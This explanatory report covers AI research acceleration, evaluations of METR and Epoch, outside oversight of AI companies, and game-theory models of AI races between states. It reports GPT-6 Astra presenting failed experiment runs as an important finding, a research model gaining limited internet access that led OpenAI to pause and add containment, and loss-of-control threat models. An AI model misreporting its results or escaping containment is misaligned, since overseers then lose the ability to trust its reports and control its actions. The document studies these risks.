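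It is uncertain whether another increase of that size would improve ability as much. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, tenfold annual growth in effective compute brings only one step a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it too grows tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues do not think anyone can settle this in advance. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, have predicted results well over limited ranges, but simple versions sometimes fail. Companies may also have to use much of the new compute on larger models that cost more to run, especially where they compete directly, as attackers and defenders do in cybersecurity.

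### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people keep doing the research at about the usual pace. Recursive improvement would change that. When AI helps a company find better algorithms, the company can use them to train a better system or run more copies of the old one, and either can do more research.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why the effect could arrive quickly. It estimates that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it rivals human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. The estimate assumes that each year companies get about 2.5 times more compute for running models and use it about ten times more efficiently. Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of effort and AI contributes 1. A year later AI contributes 25, which managers would notice but might not think revolutionary. After another year it contributes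 625, about six times as much as all the people. AI effort grows at the same rate throughout, so no sudden acceleration marks the point when it overtakes human effort.

The example flatters the machines, because research needs more than researchers. METR (2026) examined part of this problem in July, when it asked what it would mean for Anthropic's researchers to produce eight times as much code. Coding is only part of the job, so their total output would not rise eightfold. One standard economic formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, gives

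uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. All the formulas that METR tried gave more than 2. They assume that AI-written code is as good and as concise as the old code, which is doubtful, but they also assume that AI helps with nothing except coding, which makes the result too low if it helps with other tasks.

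A company whose researchers get 2.8 times as much done improves its models less than 2.8 times as fast, because experiments still take time to run and the company has the same number of chips. If researchers plan more experiments than the chips can handle, the extra ones have to wait. AI can shorten the wait by choosing better experiments, so good judgement about what to try, which researchers call research taste, may matter more than fast coding.

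If the loop overcomes such delays, growth could become faster than exponential. Suppose AI takes a year to double the speed of research, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, never adding up to more than 24 months, so in theory the speed becomes infinite within two years. This hyperbolic growth cannot continue for long in a finite world, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before then. But they do not know where the bend would come, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. If the curve flattened far above the human level, AI would already have reached superintelligence.

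People might not agree on when ordinary company research had reached superintelligence. They already disagree about the lower threshold of AGI. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that a company leader said AGI had arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called a later Anthropic model "almost" AGI, even under a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. Mollick's reason was that its abilities are "jagged", at expert level in one part of a task and well below it in another. Superintelligence will be harder to recognise, because Genewein and colleagues' definition would require comparing the system with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

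### Is research already speeding up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's review of one company, Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators there between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

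AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's narrower claim concerned well-specified tasks and rested largely on AECI, an Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, the score had been rising by about 15 points a year and then began to rise by about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

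When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration comes from scoring its earlier models too low.

Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, earlier found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People invented that technique. METR considered other causes of the acceleration at Anthropic, including more compute and more staff, and judged that a change in the growth of training compute could not explain it. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought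 other causes had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027", built its newest forecasts on this guess. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. The figure is for overall progress, so it is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching that figure by November 2026 was below 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

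All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather dismiss its whole research staff and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They got there by several methods:

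- Extending the recent trend in research taste as a straight line leads to July or September 2027.
- Extending what staff report about their own productivity leads to mid-2028, though such reports may be too optimistic.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated leads to late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027. Requiring them to match a slower pace in May 2026 as well gives a later date.

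These results agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If METR's central estimate is too high, several of the results are too early. At 1.3 times the old pace, which METR would not have found surprising, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

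The group has revised its dates before. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Earlier, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found measured progress running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to 75% in July. They now think the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the same scenario. These findings are compatible, because test scores can lag behind the scenario while AI contributes more to them than in the scenario. The 2027 date is best read as the latest in a series of forecasts that the group revises openly and often.

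Epoch AI tried to automate its own jobs. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its real work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Human graders marked the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure because an employee who submitted such work would have to revise it.

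One of the mistakes matters most for automated research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. A system that makes such mistakes can produce a lot of research very quickly, but a person still has to find out which parts are true.

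In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of test scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself.

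METR estimated how fast one company's models are improving, mostly on tasks with clear goals and checkable answers. Epoch measured the quality of the work AI finishes without help, on tasks that often need judgement. A model can fail all of Epoch's tasks and still make a laboratory much faster, because an expert may need only an hour to fix a draft that is 80% right. Epoch's results are therefore weak evidence against the estimate of 1.7. They are stronger evidence against the forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027, which requires AI to work well without the expert.

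They don't count very heavily, though. The best average rose from 65% to 82% between rounds less than a month apart, which is fast even if the tasks were not identical. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from the test after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably on most first attempts, and now partly automates that step in its own work. On balance, AI likely already speeds up research substantially in at least one company. A fully automated laboratory in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but it depends on AI's judgement improving about as fast as its coding has.

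### Many chances to test, and no obvious place to stop

Gradual progress has a safety advantage. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, people can find its faults while the stakes are fairly low and correct them in the next one. They can also check whether their tests predicted how the model behaved once many people used it.

Public use of a model can give outsiders evidence about its risks that the company's own report lacks. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. An outside review, METR (2026), found the argument inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had been using the model since its release and nobody had reported it automating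 an important field of research.

It is much harder to say when testing should lead to a halt. Every new model resembles one that has already proved safe enough, so the case for stopping at any particular model looks weak. Companies try to solve this by setting thresholds in advance, but when models improve gradually, a company can easily pass a threshold without noticing. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a possibility the public learned of when METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

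In its public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with a private version that METR was allowed to read. The central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Because the estimate was so close to a factor of 2, a small difference in wording was enough to give the public a more reassuring picture than insiders had, without anyone having to lie.

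Better measurement would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Unreleased models make the problem worse because customers, academics and rivals cannot examine them. These models also matter most for recursive improvement, since a company can use a model in its own research long before it sells access to it. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. The acceleration is much easier to see when the unreleased models are included.

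### Who can look, who can publish and who can halt

Several arrangements from late 2026 give outsiders a view of this work. Most are about observing and publishing, and all leave the power to halt the work with the companies.

| Arrangement | Who can look? | Who can publish? | Who can halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | METR, with redactions by Anthropic | Anthropic |
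| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four organisations, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, with redactions and possible delays | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's rules since its pause | OpenAI's own reviewers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and auditors hired by the companies | Not settled by the deadlines | Each company |

**METR at Anthropic.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, along with equipment and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

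METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to 凤凰网, the evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a good reason, since a study of this kind shouldn't teach developers how to speed up AI research, but other experts cannot check the most important steps in METR's reasoning. METR did have the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

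Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and called them the key step in verifying any promise by companies to slow down. Gyges objects that METR has too few people, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and that its staff are too close to those they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people.

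The complaint about independence is somewhat weaker than when Gyges made it in September, because METR has since published an estimate less reassuring than the company's own and said openly how much it had been unable to show. The complaint about authority still holds, because a bank supervisor has the legal power to order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only hope that its findings embarrass someone into acting. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, in addition to access.

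**Assessors at OpenAI.** In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having four organisations makes it less likely that one group's blind spots or friendships will decide the result. But each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, and a danger that falls between two scopes may be no one's responsibility to assess. Delays are also more harmful than in most industries, because a finding published three months late may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

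**OpenAI's pause.** In the clearest example of an actual halt, OpenAI, acting alone, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. The company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

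OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review is more important for recursive improvement because it comes before the company can use the model for its own research. But OpenAI itself conducts the reviews, decides what counts as enough evidence and gives any order to halt.

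The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for eleven days and start again. It is weaker evidence that one would stop because its models were becoming too capable. The developer paused in response to an incident that people could recognise when it happened, and steady improvement may never produce such an incident. A longer halt would also set the developer back far more, since competitors would go on working.

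**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a set of voluntary commitments, including one to work with independent external auditors or evaluators (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). The White House added deadlines in December, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

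The Accord covers companies that had not announced any arrangement like METR's with Anthropic, and common standards would make it harder for each company to choose its own test. Those standards could require an auditor to spend months examining unreleased models, or only to confirm briefly that the company has a safety team that meets. Hiring an auditor does not automatically give the auditor the right to publish, and a voluntary commitment does not give the government the power to order a halt.

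Legislators could go further than the evaluators without any new agreement. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the unredacted METR report. Lawmakers have the power to pass a law in response, but they would have to decide what to do with evidence that METR and Anthropic's own researchers were still unsure how to interpret after eleven weeks of work.

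## What does a race between states do to safety?

A race pushes each state to give up precautions for speed, and the pressure is greatest when the rivals are hostile and nearly tied. A comfortable lead eases this pressure, and that is the main safety argument for racing. Critics answer that an all-out attempt to get ahead makes rivals more hostile and could start a war. When both arguments are put into simple mathematical models, much of the dispute depends on whether the gain a state expects from winning outweighs its fear of a disaster that would harm everyone.

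### The case for racing

Most critics of racing are answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who set out the case for racing in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He first argues that a country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could get through decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

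On this view, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find that country's submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles on the ground.

Aschenbrenner also expects China to compete once its leaders understand what is at stake, so the United States would fall behind if it held back. China could already make adequate chips in 2024, though at a higher cost, and in a decade it had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the best algorithms from American companies.

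Suppose the United States is two years ahead when its researchers find that they can't tell whether their newest system is obeying them. They could stop for six months to find out and still be 18 months ahead. If they were only two months ahead, they would probably carry on. Aschenbrenner therefore wants a lead large enough to "cash in" when caution requires a pause.

A treaty would be no substitute, because a country could secretly break it and win before anyone reacted. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained it little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in exchange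 for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a superintelligence would begin with designs. Aschenbrenner replies that robots would soon build the factories, and that superhuman hacking alone might disable an enemy's forces. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, cites analysts who think simple countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligence, or that spies would soon erase any advantage.

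It is also uncertain whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

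Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use its lead to proceed cautiously. A lead doesn't make anyone safer if the country that holds it uses it to get further ahead. The Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

### How much safety does a lead buy?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

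Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it leaves the leader to win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

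s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. The second team could still win by cutting its safety to 0.05, but its expected value would be 0.05, the same as if it let the leader win (0.25 × 0.2). If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team could overtake it with a safety of just under 0.3. The second team would prefer that to the 0.1 it could expect from letting the leader win, so the leader would lose to a team taking more risk.

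| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |

Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to a maximum of 1, and so does doubling the lead. The model therefore supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead allows more caution. But a state that gets further ahead gains no safety if enmity grows in proportion. For example, if an all-out national programme doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubles the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

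These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured enmity or capability on such a scale. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Some people felt that way in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" was a slogan.

### More rivals and better information

Teams may not know how capable their rivals are, or even how capable they are themselves. Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases by giving each team a random capability between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, so that the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice as much as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

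| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, this is because the leader's lead tends to be smaller in a larger field. The average lead is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five.

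More information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. The danger is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because a team that can't tell it is behind has no special reason to take risks with safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take those risks. If capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes them whenever the second team is close.

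Both results have exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can slightly reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

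In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities can ease competition if states learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close. It can also prevent a race that would start only because a state wrongly believes it is behind. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead in score guarantees victory, so their case for ignorance may not apply to races in which luck matters more. They also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

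### Does the race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the main assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are good reasons not to race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over every other state, and that states know this and care most about their own survival.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has as much reason to stop the American project as the United States has to start it. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

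- China does not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because so large a project would be visible in its buildings, power use and supply chains.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

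If China can steal the leading state's work, the lead disappears, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast improvement. That would leave researchers little time to learn how to control the system. Failure would also be worse, because a system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its owner's.

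The third danger is that power becomes concentrated at home. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator whose robot police and soldiers would never rebel. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same power over other Americans, and could use it to stage a coup.

They conclude that states are in a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, a state wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs, with state A's listed first:

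| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's table swaps the two mixed outcomes, which would make holding back the better choice even against a racer. But the paper's explanation requires the order above.

A state in this position needs little trust in its rival to hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think even imperfect checks on an agreement could be enough. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would need to be more than 50% sure that B will hold back.

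The best defense of racing is to deny that mutual restraint is better for a state than racing alone. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret treaty-breaking amounts to the claim that racing alone is better. Katzke and Futerman can't rule out that claim from the racers' assumptions alone, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is. Those assumptions make loss of control more likely and more harmful, but a state that initially considered it very unlikely could still prefer to race.

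A defender of racing might also doubt that anyone would start a war. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least until a rival's AI is visibly improving itself. But a government that dismisses superintelligence is not racing to build it, so a defender of racing cannot easily use this reply.

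### How bad must a disaster be to stop the race?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reduce the disagreement to one condition. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development of AGI. Getting there first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra risk. A country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

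(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the shared loss is below 1.6, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is higher, both can safely hold back as long as each expects the other to do so. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, similarly concludes that accounting for accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

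Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI. Until then, careful development may bring more benefit than haste, for instance because its products are more reliable. Suppose the temptation to accelerate is worth 0.9 after subtracting the shared loss. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to be worth only 0.1 more per round than haste to keep both countries from accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to be worth 0.9 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI seems nearer, when preventing a disaster also seems most urgent.

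An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler rule for when a mutual pause, in which nobody builds superintelligence, is stable. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough, but if the two are equally large, the chance has to be 50%. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as a disaster would be bad. For example, a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might believe that a pause would lead to their own death.

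*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of catastrophe does not affect a state's choice between moving first and letting its rival move first. Everyone suffers in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, so the choice depends only on what the winner would gain. This is correct if the rival will build superintelligence anyway and would be just as careless, but it does not apply if the rival would stop too.

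An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a state's decision to race can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers the Chinese domination that would follow as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would make holding back the safer choice, even for a government that cared only about its own survival.

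### When would self-interest favour a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe if it wins. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W's maximum of 1, the loser gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

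Each state's chance of winning also depends on the gap in capability and on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is low, a small advantage nearly settles the race. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to about 82%, so pausing is at least as good as racing when

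0.5 ≥ 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This holds when C is about 1.6 or more, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that level both states race, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 each state prefers to pause even if its rival races. The thresholds fall if the outcome is less certain or the loser keeps more:

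| Level rivals | Mutual pause is stable from | Pausing is best even against a racer from |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| Loser keeps a share, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

Unequal rivals can end up in a fourth situation, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If C is 2 and the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard prefers to race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. A large lead reduces the danger here, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the remaining danger comes from the laggard, which the leader's caution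 has encouraged to race.

A laggard will not always gamble this way. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when hostility between the rivals is moderate, or the state that is behind has little capability, that state will use a risky technology only if it first draws level.

The threshold of 1.6 makes a moratorium look easier than it is. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that pause still have a 50% chance each of winning safely, so their "pause" is more like slow, careful development than a ban. If neither state would build superintelligence at all, the essay's simpler rule applies, and with a 15% risk, a catastrophe would have to be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good (0.85 divided by 0.15). Self-interest therefore supports a temporary pause that ends in safe development much more readily than a permanent ban. The assumption that a pause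 would remove all the risk is also generous.

Governments act on their estimates of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. In 2023, 61% of Americans in one poll thought AI posed risks to humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. By October 2025, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The polls and the declaration are fairly weak evidence about a race, because they show that people fear a catastrophe but not whether their leaders fear it more than losing the race. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump said in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

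Opponents of a moratorium also point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is a company's plan and doesn't show that the Chinese state is racing, but a moratorium would have to bind such companies too. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

### Companies, spies and uncertain leads

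The models treat each country as a single player. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, although companies lead most of the work and compete with one another at home. The United States could be two years ahead of China while its best company was only a month ahead of the next. That company would have little room for caution unless the government made its domestic rivals slow down too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more competitors shifts its resources towards speed. Elections can also discourage caution. A president who faces one in a year may not want to explain why the country has paused, even if a pause would benefit the country over ten years.

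A state can't count on using a two-year lead to work on safety if its rival can quickly steal the research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a theft that cuts the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 also halves the leader's safety. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could simply steal the key algorithms.

The leading state may not know how far ahead it is, or even that it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could look at the same evidence and both conclude they were behind, and both might then cut precautions to catch up. They could also both conclude they were ahead and go into a crisis expecting to win.

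Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect to the one Armstrong and colleagues found. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies choose how fast to advance while both face the risk of a shared disaster. When the companies can't see each other's capabilities, it is harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety only once, whereas rivals pacing themselves over several years need to see that the other side is still holding back.

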